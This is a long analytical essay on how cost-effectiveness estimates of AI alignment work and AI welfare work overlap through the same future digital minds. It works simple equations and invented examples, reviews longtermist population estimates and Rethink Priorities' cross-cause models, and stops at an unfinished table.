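# Double counting and correlated parameters when modeling alignment and AI welfare together

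## How the same digital minds enter two estimates

In cost-effectiveness analysis, double counting means including the same welfare gain more than once in a total. It can happen when someone adds up the value of two projects that serve the same beneficiaries, as alignment work and AI welfare work may do. Alignment work aims to make advanced AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Its supporters often value it for the catastrophe it might avert and the very large future that would follow. AI welfare work aims to improve the lives of digital minds or prevent bad lives. A digital mind is a computer-based system that is, or may be, conscious or otherwise able to fare well or badly. Several writers who have tried to estimate the size of the future think that most of its inhabitants could be digital minds. If they are right, the estimated value of alignment work comes largely from the existence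 of the same beings whose treatment AI welfare work aims to improve.

This overlap is not an error in itself. If a vaccine keeps a child alive and a school then improves her life, both projects can fairly count her among the people they helped. The error arises if the vaccine's backers value her life as though she had already been to the school, the school's backers assume that she is certain to survive, and someone adds the two figures together.

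### Expected value, existential risk and cost-effectiveness

Most estimates of this kind come from longtermists, who think that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) set out the usual method in *The case for strong longtermism*. The expected value of an option is the average of the values it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities, so a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives has an expected value of five lives. A benefit is an increase in value over some status quo, which they take to be a world where the money is wasted. Cost-effectiveness is the benefit per unit of money. Their benchmark is distributing malaria bednets, which saves a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

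Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of the future's value. Greaves and MacAskill put the existential risk from AI over the coming century at 0.1% or more, and they guess that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction of 0.001 percentage points for the $1 billion. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ future beings, each $100 would then do as much good as saving a trillion lives. On their most restricted estimate, 10¹⁴ beings, it would do as much good as saving 100 lives. They admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI numbers.

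Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, biological or not, though the restricted estimate leaves digital beings out. "A trillion lives" in an estimate of what AI safety is worth may well include digital minds without the reader knowing it.

### Why most future welfare may be digital

Shiller (2022), in *The importance of getting digital consciousness right*, writes that the vast majority of potential future welfare "plausibly belongs to digital minds". He argues that biological bodies need food, medicine, schooling and a habitable planet, so a society that wants to grow without destroying nature, or to settle other worlds, would find it much easier to do so with software. He also thinks that disease and death would be comparatively easy to reduce among digital minds. He hedges all these claims heavily. His main worry is that we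 will fill the future with systems that merely act as if they were conscious. He regards that outcome as similar to an existential risk, and perhaps as important to avoid as extinction, because so much of the potential welfare would be digital.

Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, in *Digital Minds*, reach a similar view of the stakes. Their definition of a digital mind is narrower than the one above, covering only conscious individuals whose psychological states come from an inorganic computational substrate. They argue that if there are incentives to build such systems, their population could grow very rapidly, because software is easy to copy. Each mind might also have more welfare at stake than a human, since fast circuitry could conceivably give it many lifetimes of experience in a few hours.

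Much of this goes back to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020). A digital population might grow as much in one human lifetime as a human population does in centuries. Digital minds should also be cheaper to maintain, as hardware costs fall and virtual goods replace housing and transport. The paper's most interesting argument is that a digital mind's pleasures could in principle be made as strong as our worst torments. Evolution may have given us pains that are more intense than our pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating affects those chances nearly as much per second. The designers of a digital mind would not be bound by that constraint.

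Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates how many such minds there might be. Starting from the roughly 20 watts that a human brain uses, he calculates that one percent of the sunlight falling on Earth could sustain around 140 trillion minds. (His footnote divides by 12 watts, not 20. Dividing by 20 gives about 85 trillion, but the difference hardly matters here.) He then scales the figure up to the Sun's whole output and to the stars of the galaxy. The table gives his rounded estimates and the ratio calculated from them.

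| Where civilisation ends up | Future lives, biological | Future lives, digital | Digital per biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 10,000 |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ | 1,000 |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ | 1 billion |

When estimates of the number of digital minds are this large, even a small chance that such minds are possible greatly raises the expected total. The forum essay *digital minds are most of what matters* takes this argument furthest, claiming that even someone who is fairly sure digital minds are impossible should think that nearly all expected future minds are digital. In Newberry's Earth-only row, a 1% chance that digital minds are possible still gives about a hundred expected digital lives for every biological one.

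Newberry's figures describe how many lives a region could support, but Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, gives good reasons to doubt that it will hold that many. Demographers expect the human population to peak this century and then shrink, and some projections that Thorstad cites leave only 20 to 30 billion people still to be born. He excludes digital lives from that calculation because their possibility, likelihood and value are all open questions. He adds that digital populations programmed to value expansion may come much closer than humans to filling the available room. His objection therefore reduces the human part of the future most, so a reader who accepts it should expect a smaller future and may well conclude that a larger share of it is digital.

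A more direct challenge is that digital minds may never be built in large numbers. Mogensen and colleagues allow that digital minds could remain curiosities if the designs that produce consciousness have little commercial value. That possibility seems to deserve real weight, and it means the digital share of future welfare could be anything from nothing to almost everything. The claim that the future is mostly digital is only a plausible bet about expected value.

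### One equation for both projects

A very simple model is enough to show how the two kinds of work meet. Let p be the chance that alignment succeeds. Let H be the human welfare in the future that follows, and D the digital welfare that it would contain if every digital life were of full quality. Let w be the average quality those digital lives really have, with 1 for full quality, 0 for lives with no net value, and negative numbers for lives that are worse than nothing. The value of the future, meaning the total expected welfare after the present risk, is then

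V = p(H + Dw)

In words: the chance of getting the future at all, times the human and digital welfare in it.

The equation assumes that the digital minds are sentient, which is a large assumption, and assigns a value of zero to a future in which alignment fails. It also assumes that AI welfare work can still change w, which would stop being true after a lock-in, a state in which the treatment of digital minds becomes fixed for a very long time. And it uses a single number for each quantity, although all of them are uncertain. Thorstad criticizes a biosecurity model because its makers estimated the level of risk and the number of future lives separately, although risky futures hold fewer lives. A fuller model would address this with a shared draw, which is one sampled value of an uncertain quantity used in every estimate that contains it.

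The equation resembles one in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), which approximates the value of the future as Surviving times Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is how good the future is if we do avoid it, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. MacAskill lists better decisions about the rights of digital beings among the ways to raise Flourishing. Surviving corresponds to p, and the bracket H + Dw splits Flourishing into human and digital parts.

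Now suppose that an alignment project raises p by a small amount, Δp, and leaves everything else alone. The value of the future goes from p(H + Dw) to (p + Δp)(H + Dw), and the difference is

value of alignment work = Δp(H + Dw)

Suppose instead that an AI welfare project raises the quality of digital lives by Δw. The value goes from p(H + Dw) to p(H + D(w + Δw)). The human part cancels, and what remains is

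value of AI welfare work = pDΔw

Both formulas include D. Alignment work raises the chance that the whole future happens, including digital minds with whatever quality of life they would have. AI welfare work improves their quality of life, but has this benefit only if that future happens.

Each project's value therefore depends on the other's variable. AI welfare work is worth more when p is high. Alignment work is worth more when w is high, because the future it protects is better. If w is low enough, the bracket turns negative, and raising the chance of that future would do harm. With H at 10 and D at 90, this happens once w falls below about −0.11.

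All this assumes that we add up welfare across everyone who will ever live, including beings who would not exist without the alignment work. Some people deny that there is any reason to create happy beings. If they are right, most of D drops out of the value of alignment work, but it need not drop out of the value of AI welfare work, because minds that are created anyway can still fare well or badly. *digital minds are most of what matters* uses this point to defend concern for digital minds against that view. The overlap between the two estimates therefore depends partly on the total view in population ethics, and it shrinks for anyone who rejects the total view.

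The formula pDΔw also leaves out two ways the projects may interact in practice. Mogensen and colleagues point out that extending moral consideration to frontier systems could make it harder to keep them safe, which would lower p. They note that it could also strengthen the case for going slowly and carefully, which might raise p.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Let H = 10 and D = 90, so that digital minds could hold nine-tenths of the future's welfare, a very modest share compared with Newberry's ratios. Suppose that alignment has an 80% chance of success today and that a large alignment programme would raise it to 82%. Suppose also that digital lives would have an average quality of 0.4 and that a large welfare programme would raise it to 0.6.

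With neither programme, the value of the future is 0.80 × (10 + 90 × 0.4) = 36.80.

The alignment programme alone adds 0.02 × (10 + 36) = 0.92.

The welfare programme alone adds 0.80 × 90 × 0.2 = 14.40.

With both programmes, the value of the future is 0.82 × (10 + 90 × 0.6) = 52.48, which is 15.68 more than we started with.

AI welfare work comes out ahead in this example because w rises by 0.2 and p by only 0.02. No evidence supports either figure, so the example doesn't show that AI welfare work is the better use of money.

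When a funder has to choose between the two programmes, both of the figures she compares, 0.92 and 14.40, correctly include D. Each figure estimates how much better the future would be, compared with the same status quo, if she funded that programme and nothing else. She doesn't add the figures together, so no gain is counted twice. If an analyst removed digital minds from the alignment estimate to avoid double counting, the estimate would fall to 0.02 × 10 = 0.20, leaving out more than three-quarters of the programme's value. The same reasoning applies to two small grants, one to each field, that compete for the same money.

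Adding the separate gains gives 0.92 + 14.40 = 15.32, which is 0.36 less than the true joint gain. The difference is the interaction term, the part of the joint gain that exists only because both programmes succeed. It equals ΔpΔw, here 0.02 × 90 × 0.2. The alignment programme raises the chance of the future by 2 percentage points, the welfare programme makes the digital lives in that future better by 18 units, and the interaction term is the value of that improvement over the added 2 percentage points.

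The value of the future can be drawn as the area of a rectangle with height p and width H + Dw. Alignment work adds a thin strip along the top, and welfare work adds a broad strip down the side. When both go ahead, they also add a small piece in the corner where the strips would meet. This piece is the interaction term. The total should include it once, but reasonable rules differ on how much credit for it each programme deserves.

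### Two ways to get the total wrong

Suppose that each team values its own programme as if the other's had already succeeded. The alignment team assumes that digital lives will have a quality of 0.6 by the time its work pays off, and claims a gain of 0.02 × (10 + 54) = 1.28. The welfare team assumes that alignment will have an 82% chance of success, and claims 0.82 × 18 = 14.76. Each figure is correct for someone who knows that the other programme will go ahead, but their sum, 16.04, is 0.36 too high because both figures include the corner of the rectangle. This is double counting in the strict sense, because one identifiable gain appears in the total twice.

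Now suppose that the teams make assumptions that make their own work look more valuable. The alignment team assumes that digital lives are already of full quality (w = 1) and claims 0.02 × 100 = 2.00. The welfare team assumes that the future is guaranteed (p = 1) and claims 90 × 0.2 = 18.00. The total is 20.00, which exceeds the true value by 4.32, an error twelve times as large as the double counting.

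| How the teams value their programmes | Alignment | AI welfare | Sum | Welfare gain per unit of alignment gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone, from today's baseline | 0.92 | 14.40 | 15.32 | 15.7 |
| Each as if the other had succeeded | 1.28 | 14.76 | 16.04 | 11.5 |
| Alignment at w = 1, welfare at p = 1 | 2.00 | 18.00 | 20.00 | 9.0 |
| True joint gain | | | 15.68 | |

The 20.00 comes from a different mistake, which is inconsistent baselines rather than double counting. The two teams value their projects against assumptions about the future that cannot both hold, so no possible world contains both gains. The alignment team assumes that digital lives are already of full quality, which would leave the welfare team with nothing to do, and the welfare team assumes that the future is already guaranteed, which would leave the alignment team with nothing to do.

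Inconsistent baselines also distort the comparison between the projects, even if nobody adds the two estimates together. They more than double the alignment figure, from 0.92 to 2.00, but raise the welfare figure by only a quarter. Suppose the welfare programme costs ten times as much as the alignment programme. Measured from the true baseline, it does 1.44 units of good for the same money that buys 0.92 units from the alignment programme, so it is the better value. Measured from the inconsistent baselines, the figures are 1.80 and 2.00, so the funder wrongly chooses the alignment programme.

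An estimate of what alignment work is worth often begins with a count of future lives. When Greaves and MacAskill convert a reduction in extinction risk into a number of lives saved, they count each future life as much as a life saved today, on the stated assumption that people will on average have lives of significantly positive welfare. That convention is reasonable for a paper about the size of the future. An advocate of AI welfare work starts from a much more pessimistic assumption. Mogensen and colleagues think that if people create digital minds on a large scale, they will by default treat them as mere tools on a large scale. Each starting point may be defensible, but someone who takes the value of alignment from the first and the value of AI welfare from the second is using two different values of w in one comparison.

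The opposite mistake, treating survival as certain, has already distorted a cost estimate in biosecurity. Thorstad examines a 2017 model by Millett and Snyder-Beattie of a $250 billion programme to cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by one percent. They assumed that, unless a biological catastrophe struck, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years, which leaves out every other extinction risk. When Thorstad included the other risks, for a total of 20% per century, the cost of saving a year of life under one of their three risk estimates rose from between $31 and $1,600 to between $12,500 and $625,000. At a total risk of 1% per century, the cost barely changed. An unrealistic p may therefore make little difference or change the answer by a factor of 400, depending on how high the risk is and how long it lasts.

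Even a shared baseline of w = 0.4 might be wrong for the alignment programme. MacAskill's series gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and Flourishing is 19%. In the badly run world, the risk is 38% and Flourishing is 1%. If somebody's work has prevented a catastrophe, we are almost certainly in the badly run world, where most of the catastrophes are, so expected Flourishing is 1.9% rather than the overall average of 10%. If digital minds fare worst where alignment is most likely to fail, the quality of life used in Δp(H + Dw) should likewise be lower than the average. MacAskill mentions an opposing possibility. Very efficient algorithms would make an AI takeover more likely, but they would also let us get more value out of the same computing power, so the worlds most at risk could be the most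 valuable. He thinks the first effect is probably stronger but says this is debatable.

### Small grants and whole causes

The interaction term is the product of two changes, so it shrinks much faster than either of them. Suppose both programmes in the invented example were a thousand times smaller, so that p rises by 0.00002 and w by 0.0002. The alignment grant is now worth 0.00092 and the welfare grant 0.0144. Their interaction is worth 0.00000036, about one part in forty thousand of the joint gain, compared with one part in forty-four in the original example. A foundation that makes ordinary grants can ignore the interaction term. It could even let each grantee assume that the other will succeed, and the total would hardly change.

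Inconsistent baselines cause errors even when grants are tiny, because the errors come from the levels at which the teams set p and w. If the teams value the same two tiny grants at w = 1 and p = 1, they get 0.002 for the alignment grant and 0.018 for the welfare grant. The sum is still about 30% too high, and the welfare grant still looks nine times as good as the alignment grant when it is nearly sixteen times as good. Someone ranking grants at the margin therefore needs to check whether both estimates start from the same p and the same w.

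The interaction term can be huge for totals over whole causes. MacAskill illustrates his argument with Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, so the expected value of the future is 8% of the value of the best feasible one. Completely solving survival alone would add 2 percentage points, and doing the same for flourishing would add 72. If we extend his figures, solving both would add 92 points, raising the total from 8% to 100%. The separate gains sum to only 74 points, so the interaction term is 18 points, nine times the gain from solving survival alone.

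Now suppose advocates of each cause assume that the other will be solved. Solving survival would then be worth 20 points and solving flourishing 90, for a total of 110, which is more than the value of the best future we could feasibly have. In this extreme case, double counting and inconsistent baselines are the same mistake, because assuming that the other cause has completely succeeded means setting the other variable to 1.

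## Birnbaum's comparison of digital minds with AI safety

People choosing a field to work in usually compare whole causes, and they seldom have a joint model of the future. Birnbaum (2026), in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, compares digital minds, AI safety and animal welfare. AI safety is a wider field than alignment, but the argument for its astronomical value is the same. Birnbaum wrote the post after a conference on AI consciousness and welfare. He arrived thinking that digital minds might be a top cause, and left thinking that the stakes could be enormous but that our present means of affecting them may be weaker than he had supposed. He claims only medium confidence, and he expects that we would learn little from a fully quantitative comparison at this stage.

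### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Birnbaum compares digital minds with AI safety on scale, tractability and neglectedness, a method common among effective altruists. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more worker or dollar would increase the effort, so it is high for small fields. Multiplying all three gives the good that one more worker or dollar would do. Birnbaum gives rough inputs for this calculation but doesn't multiply them.

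| | Digital minds | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Perhaps 10⁵⁴ to 10⁵⁸ far-future individuals, mostly digital | Too uncertain to quantify |
| Tractability | Probably much harder to justify and carry out | The easier of the two |
| Full-time workers | Fewer than 50 | A few thousand |
| Funding | Probably low millions | A few hundred million |

Neglectedness is the easiest of these factors to quantify. One more person makes the digital minds field, with 50 people, 2% larger. If we read "a few thousand" as 3,000, one more person makes AI safety about 0.033% larger. This gives digital minds a sixty-fold advantage, which AI safety has to make up on scale and tractability combined. Birnbaum discounts this advantage somewhat because of timing. Many people think that existential risk from AI is highest now and will later fall, leaving little to do about it then, but he finds it much less clear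 that work on digital minds has a deadline.

Birnbaum doubts that the problem is tractable, mostly because we have no reliable indicators of consciousness in AI systems and understand very little about what welfare states they might have. David Reinstein, in a comment on the post, thinks this makes the problem fundamentally intractable. Even if something in an AI system has feelings, he sees no reason why the part that produces the text would have access to them. Nick Laing replies that AI systems can at least tell us something, whereas with animals we have to interpret behaviour. Reinstein's argument seems stronger, since a system trained on human writing will produce human-sounding reports whether or not it feels anything. A company could still adopt some of the policies that Birnbaum lists, such as preserving a model's weights, without settling the question, but it would have trouble finding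 out whether they had helped.

### The same minds on both sides

Birnbaum notices both halves of the overlap. He argues that if digital minds matter soon, it's because very sophisticated systems will arrive soon, and such systems could also cause a catastrophe. Reducing existential risk is therefore a prerequisite for any good future for digital minds. The p in pDΔw, the earlier formula for the value of AI welfare work, represents this dependence. He also writes that much of the astronomical value people credit to AI safety plausibly depends on future digital populations having morally significant lives. The D in Δp(H + Dw) represents those populations. He doesn't say how a comparison should treat a population that belongs to both causes. His outline even lists the range of 10⁵⁴ to 10⁵⁸ under AI safety, in a passage about the scale of digital minds.

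Birnbaum doesn't double count, because he doesn't add anything up, but a problem arises if a reader uses the number of digital minds as the score for scale. *digital minds are most of what matters* cites an estimate of 10⁵⁸ digital minds and ends by asking for donations to Eleos AI, a group that works on AI welfare. An advocate of AI safety can cite the same minds as what would be lost to extinction. Both uses are legitimate, but the number doesn't measure the scale of either cause.

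Scoring each cause by the welfare its beneficiaries could have can be very misleading, because scale is supposed to measure the good done by solving the problem. In the invented example from the last section, the future could hold 100 units of welfare, 90 of them digital. This method gives alignment 100 and AI welfare 90, so they look nearly tied. But solving alignment completely would raise p from 0.8 to 1 and add 0.2 × 46 = 9.2 units. Solving AI welfare completely would raise w from 0.4 to 1 and add 0.8 × 90 × 0.6 = 43.2 units, nearly five times as much.

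When D is so large that we can ignore the human part, it drops out of this comparison altogether. The scale of AI welfare divided by the scale of alignment is then

p(1 − w) / ((1 − p)w)

At the invented values this comes to 6, whether D is 10⁵⁴ or 10⁵⁸. A huge population is a good reason to rank either cause above one with a fixed number of beneficiaries, such as the roughly 450 billion shrimp that Birnbaum says people slaughter every year. How the two causes rank against each other depends on how likely survival already is and how well digital minds would fare by default, not on population size. Birnbaum puts the default welfare of AI systems, and our leverage over it, at the top of his list of open questions.

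### Where the population figure comes from

The figure of 10⁵⁸ comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a technologically mature civilisation that sends out self-replicating probes at 50% or 99% of the speed of light, reaching a great many stars before the expansion of the universe carries the rest out of range. Around the stars it builds Dyson spheres, sets of solar collectors that catch most of a star's output. The energy runs computers close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information, for as long as the stars shine. *Superintelligence 8*, an online summary of the chapter, puts the total at 10⁸⁵ or more operations and equates this with 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. That is 10²⁷ operations per life, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ a second for a hundred years.

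Bostrom rightly calls his assumptions about computing quite conservative, because reversible computing, or waiting for the universe to cool, could add several orders of magnitude to his estimate. But he also assumes that no other civilisation is in the way and that somebody builds the computers. Newberry points out that such figures describe how many people could exist, not how many we should expect.

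Bostrom also assumes that the emulations live "rich and happy lives", which sets w at 1. That is reasonable when the aim is to show how much a catastrophe might destroy, but someone who uses his figure to value AI welfare work has to drop the assumption. Bostrom himself didn't take it for granted. After comparing the happiness of each life to a single teardrop of joy, he writes that we had better make sure "these truly are tears of joy".

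The lower end of the range, 10⁵⁴, is also Newberry's figure for the number of digital lives in the affectable universe, the part of the universe that we could ever influence. He multiplies 10⁴⁴ lives per century by 10¹⁰ centuries. His estimate of the expected number of future lives is far lower, about 10³⁰, and the two are hard to reconcile. An expected total of 10³⁰ implies that a future with 10⁵⁴ lives has a probability of at most one in 10²⁴, yet he calls it unduly sceptical to believe that intergalactic travel is close to impossible.

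Birnbaum's range badly understates how uncertain D is, because both ends describe a civilisation that has filled the reachable universe with computers, and they differ mainly in how efficient the computers are. He warns that these numbers are extremely sensitive to speculative assumptions, and he thinks the argument for vast digital populations needs "substantially more work". The number of digital minds may not even be the main uncertainty. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, notes that discussions of digital minds focus on their number and their chance of being sentient, and tend to leave out how much welfare each one would have. He is open to the possibility that most of the total welfare belongs to very simple programs, or to a few beings the size of planets.

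### The formula for AI safety

Birnbaum writes that the effect of AI safety on existential risk is approximately the number of expected future lives (he types "levels") divided by the absolute risk reduction. He must have meant to multiply. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion could reduce the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or 10⁻⁵. If there are 10⁵⁴ future lives, multiplying gives 10⁴⁹ expected lives, while dividing gives 10⁵⁹, which is 100,000 times the assumed total. Dividing would also make a programme that was ten times less effective score ten times higher. The error doesn't affect the rest of the post, because Birnbaum immediately says that the quantity is too uncertain to estimate responsibly.

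His formula correctly uses the absolute reduction in risk, a detail that is easy to overlook. Thorstad explains that a 20% relative reduction takes a risk from 10% to 8%, while a 20% absolute reduction takes it from 30% to 10%. Only the absolute figure can be multiplied by the number of lives. Greaves and MacAskill's 1% is relative, so using it would overstate the benefit by a factor of a thousand.

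Even the corrected product is an odd measure of scale, because it includes the risk reduction that a project achieves, which already reflects how hard the problem is. If a reader uses the product to score scale and then marks AI safety down for tractability, the same difficulty counts against AI safety twice. The product also needs a factor for quality of life.

### Splitting digital minds by period

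Birnbaum distinguishes two ways work on digital minds might do good. It might help near-term minds, which would be worthwhile if they soon make up a substantial share of the welfare we can influence, or if their welfare is unusually easy to influence (for instance, by not creating them). It might also shape the far future, where digital minds may vastly outnumber biological ones. He worries that later institutions or aligned AI systems may decide how digital minds fare in the far future, whatever we do now. Most projects would have some effect on both periods, but their value can depend greatly on which period one cares about. Rigorous tests of AI welfare look good for the near term, but he is less sure they matter in the long run.

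The near-term populations are tiny by comparison. Shiller (2025), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, suggests that hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. He counts systems with observable traits such as agency and personality, whether or not they are sentient. Birnbaum also mentions a higher forecast from a survey of experts. A surprising number of them think that digital minds could have as much welfare as a trillion humans within ten years of the first one.

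This suggests a tidy way to remove the overlap: credit AI welfare work with the near-term minds and alignment with the far-future ones. To see whether it works, suppose that 5 of the 90 units of digital welfare in the invented example belong to near-term minds who will live whether or not alignment succeeds. The other 85 belong to minds who will exist only if it does. With w₁ for the quality of near-term digital lives and w₂ for the quality of later ones, the value of the future becomes

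V = 5w₁ + p(10 + 85w₂)

Both qualities start at 0.4. A welfare programme that raises w₁ to 0.6 adds 5 × 0.2 = 1.00. An alignment programme that raises p from 0.80 to 0.82 adds 0.02 × (10 + 34) = 0.88. Together they add exactly 1.88, with no interaction term, so the overlap is gone. But the alignment team has to make the same split. If it keeps using the old total for the whole future, it claims 0.92, which includes 0.04 for near-term lives that it did not help secure.

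A date such as 2050 would also be the wrong dividing line, because on Birnbaum's account the systems that might have welfare soon are also the ones that might cause a catastrophe. Some near-term minds will live before the danger has passed, and others will live only if we survive it. The alignment estimate should include the second group, however early they live, so the overlap remains for them.

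A bigger problem is that early treatment may set norms for later minds. If a tenth of the near-term improvement carries over, w₂ rises from 0.40 to 0.42. This adds a benefit of 0.80 × 85 × 0.02 = 1.36, more than the direct benefit of 1.00, and brings back a small interaction term of 0.034. With populations like Birnbaum's, such as a trillion near-term minds and 10⁵⁴ later ones, the far-future benefit exceeds the near-term one if more than about one part in 10⁴² of the improvement carries over.

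One could reasonably refuse to count effects this small and uncertain. That would keep the periods separate, but the same rule has to apply to alignment, whose far-future value also depends on today's work having an effect that lasts for billions of years.

### When the population is smaller than its maximum

Thorstad's argument that a population need not grow to fill the room available is still the best reason to distrust the large values of D. Human fertility fell from over five births per woman in 1965 to about 2.3 because norms and working lives changed, even though we could support far more people.

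Population dynamics can matter a great deal even in a future of rapid space settlement. Thorstad starts from a model by Christian Tarsney in which humans spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, spending $1 million on preventing extinction is better than spending it on the best short-term projects as long as the risk of extinction is below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad then assumes that settlers take a thousand years to fill each planet before they travel the five light-years to the next. This lowers the threshold to about 0.145% per century. At the original threshold, the short-term project is now five hundred times better.

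It isn't obvious how much of this applies to digital minds. The thousand-year pause exists because human colonists need many generations to crowd a planet, whereas software can copy itself. *Digital People Would Be an Even Bigger Deal* adds that digital people could increase their own numbers by doing all the work needed to produce more computers. But their numbers also depend on demand. Shiller bases one half of his estimate on the uses people might have for digital minds and how quickly they would adopt each one. Weak demand could keep a digital population far below the maximum possible, much as parents' choices do for the human population.

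Thorstad suggests that digital populations may come nearer to the ceiling than human ones. If so, anyone who values very large digital populations may want to prioritize their development and safety over the safety and well-being of future humans. Thorstad draws this uncomfortable implication himself and leaves readers to judge it.

Later risks would also shrink the population. At a 20% risk of extinction per century, a civilisation can expect only about four more centuries, so Thorstad cuts an estimate of 10³⁶ lives in the Milky Way to 4 × 10²⁵. The same calculation reduces Newberry's digital figure for the affectable universe from 10⁵⁴ lives to 4 × 10⁴⁴.

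Any correction to D has to be applied to both estimates. Thorstad directs his criticism at the value of reducing existential risk, so a reader might correct the alignment estimate but still use Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁸ in an argument for AI welfare. If the alignment estimate used Newberry's expected total of 10³⁰ while the AI welfare estimate used Bostrom's figure, AI welfare work would look 10²⁸ times better relative to alignment than it should.

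A consistent correction changes the comparison only when D is small enough for human welfare to affect the result. In the invented example with the original programmes, the welfare programme was worth 15.7 times as much as the alignment programme. If D falls from 90 to 9, the ratio falls to 5.3. If D falls to 0.9, the alignment programme is worth more, at 0.21 against 0.14, because it still protects the ten units of human welfare. If human welfare shrank in the same proportion as digital welfare, the ratio would stay at 15.7 however small both became.

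## Rethink Priorities' cross-cause models

Birnbaum doubted that we would learn much yet from a fully quantitative comparison, but the research organisation Rethink Priorities has built two models that compare very different causes on a single scale. Although neither includes AI welfare work, both include estimates of the value of preventing catastrophe, and the second has much of what a joint estimate would need.

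### The 2023 model

Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model, released in 2023, covers projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. It estimates how many disability-adjusted life-years (years of healthy human life lost to illness or early death) a project averts per $1,000. Users enter a range of possible values for each uncertain quantity. In each of 150,000 runs, the software draws a random value for each quantity and calculates what the project would achieve. It also randomly determines whether critical events go well, so a campaign with a 30% chance of failing achieves nothing in about 30% of the runs.

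For existential risk, each run compares the years of human life lived with and without the project. The team assumes that a project can change the risk for a few decades but not permanently. In many runs the project makes no difference, either because no catastrophe was coming or because the catastrophe happens anyway. In other runs, it prevents human extinction or backfires and causes it.

The value of preventing an extinction depends on how many people would have lived. By default, the model covers only the next 1,000 years and limits the population to what Earth can support. For longer periods, users can include a simple model of space settlement, in which humanity spreads in every direction at a constant speed. Doubling the speed makes the settled volume eight times as large. The team found that this speed and the time until extinction affected the results more than anything else. With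 a long future, so much of the expected value came from so few runs that the estimate kept switching between positive and negative, and it took billions of runs to stabilize.

### Digital minds as extra people per star

One reader of the announcement objected that other sources would produce more than 10²⁰ times as much future value as biological humans, and that users would find it hard to correct for this. Rethink Priorities replied that anyone who expects each star to host a quintillion minds can enter a quintillion as the population per star. The team admitted that using this setting for digital people was "a last-minute choice", since they had meant it for humans. The setting also appears only after the user extends the period beyond 1,000 years. Digital minds therefore add nothing to the model's estimate of future value unless a user includes them.

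The user can set D, the size of the digital population, but can't separately set w, the quality of digital lives, or s, the chance that they are sentient. The team assumed that future beings would have the same welfare as we do. A user could adjust for this by entering a smaller population. For example, if she thinks there is a 10% chance of sentience, she could enter a tenth of a quintillion instead of a quintillion. That gives the right expected value for alignment work, but she still can't enter an AI welfare project, because the model doesn't include trajectory changes, which are lasting changes in how good the future is rather than in whether it happens.

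The team considered giving future beings a different level of welfare but decided that it made little difference to the overall results. Leaving this out is fair in a comparison with bednets, because the population is uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude and no plausible change in welfare level could matter as much. It would be a serious omission in a comparison with AI welfare work, where a very large D cancels out but the welfare level of digital beings does not.

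The model also draws every parameter independently. Rethink Priorities warns that correlations between parameters could reverse its conclusions. If projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity settles space quickly, more of their harm would occur in the largest futures, and their expected value might be massively negative.

In another of the team's examples, shrimp have a high moral weight, and learning this would lead us to think that digital minds are possible too. The worlds in which shrimp welfare work does the most good are then also the worlds with the largest future populations to protect from runaway AI. This correlation wouldn't change the expected value of either project, because each quantity enters only one of the estimates, but it would change how the projects compare in any particular world. The overview doesn't describe any shared draw that would link two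 projects in this way.

Laura Duffy, who helped design the model, made her own estimates comparing existential risk projects with bednets and campaigns for hens and shrimp. She cautioned that the estimates count only the first-order effects of spending on each cause, and that the causes probably interact.

### From simulations to scores

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among existing charitable funds, and the Donor Compass, a quiz that recommends a split based on the user's own beliefs. Both run on a new model, which at launch covered eight funds: two for global health, three for animal welfare, and one each for nuclear weapons policy, biosecurity and AI safety. None is for digital minds. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* lists digital minds and AI welfare among areas the team may consider in the longer term.

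Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a model that first simulates each fund's effects thousands or millions of times, in whatever units suit the fund's work, such as years of chicken suffering averted. The model sorts these effects into six periods, from the first five years to everything after 500 years. It then gives each fund a single score under each worldview, a set of moral and empirical assumptions. It combines the worldviews' preferences to allocate the budget in steps of $2 million. A fund becomes less cost-effective as it receives money, so another fund may overtake it.

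The scoring is easiest to follow in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, which uses a slightly older version of the data. For each kind of effect,

score = moral weight × sum over the periods of (effect in the period × weight on the period)

GiveWell, which funds global health charities, has life-saving effects of 11,706, 910, 325 and 65 in the first four periods and none afterwards. The example worldview gives those periods weights of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, and a human life-year a moral weight of 1. GiveWell's score for saving lives is therefore about 12,900. The benefits of better health and higher incomes raise its total score to 20,024.

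Funds that reduce existential risk have effects of around 10³² human life-years in the last period. This worldview weights that period at only 0.1, but the funds still score about 10³¹.

The score also depends on the worldview's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral worldview averages the simulated results. An "upside-sceptical" one gives full weight to results up to the 97.5th percentile, then less and less, falling to 1% of full weight at the 99th percentile and zero by the 99.9th. At launch there were eight risk profiles. The next table compares two of them, with everything else in the example worldview unchanged.

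| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-sceptical score |
|---|---|---|
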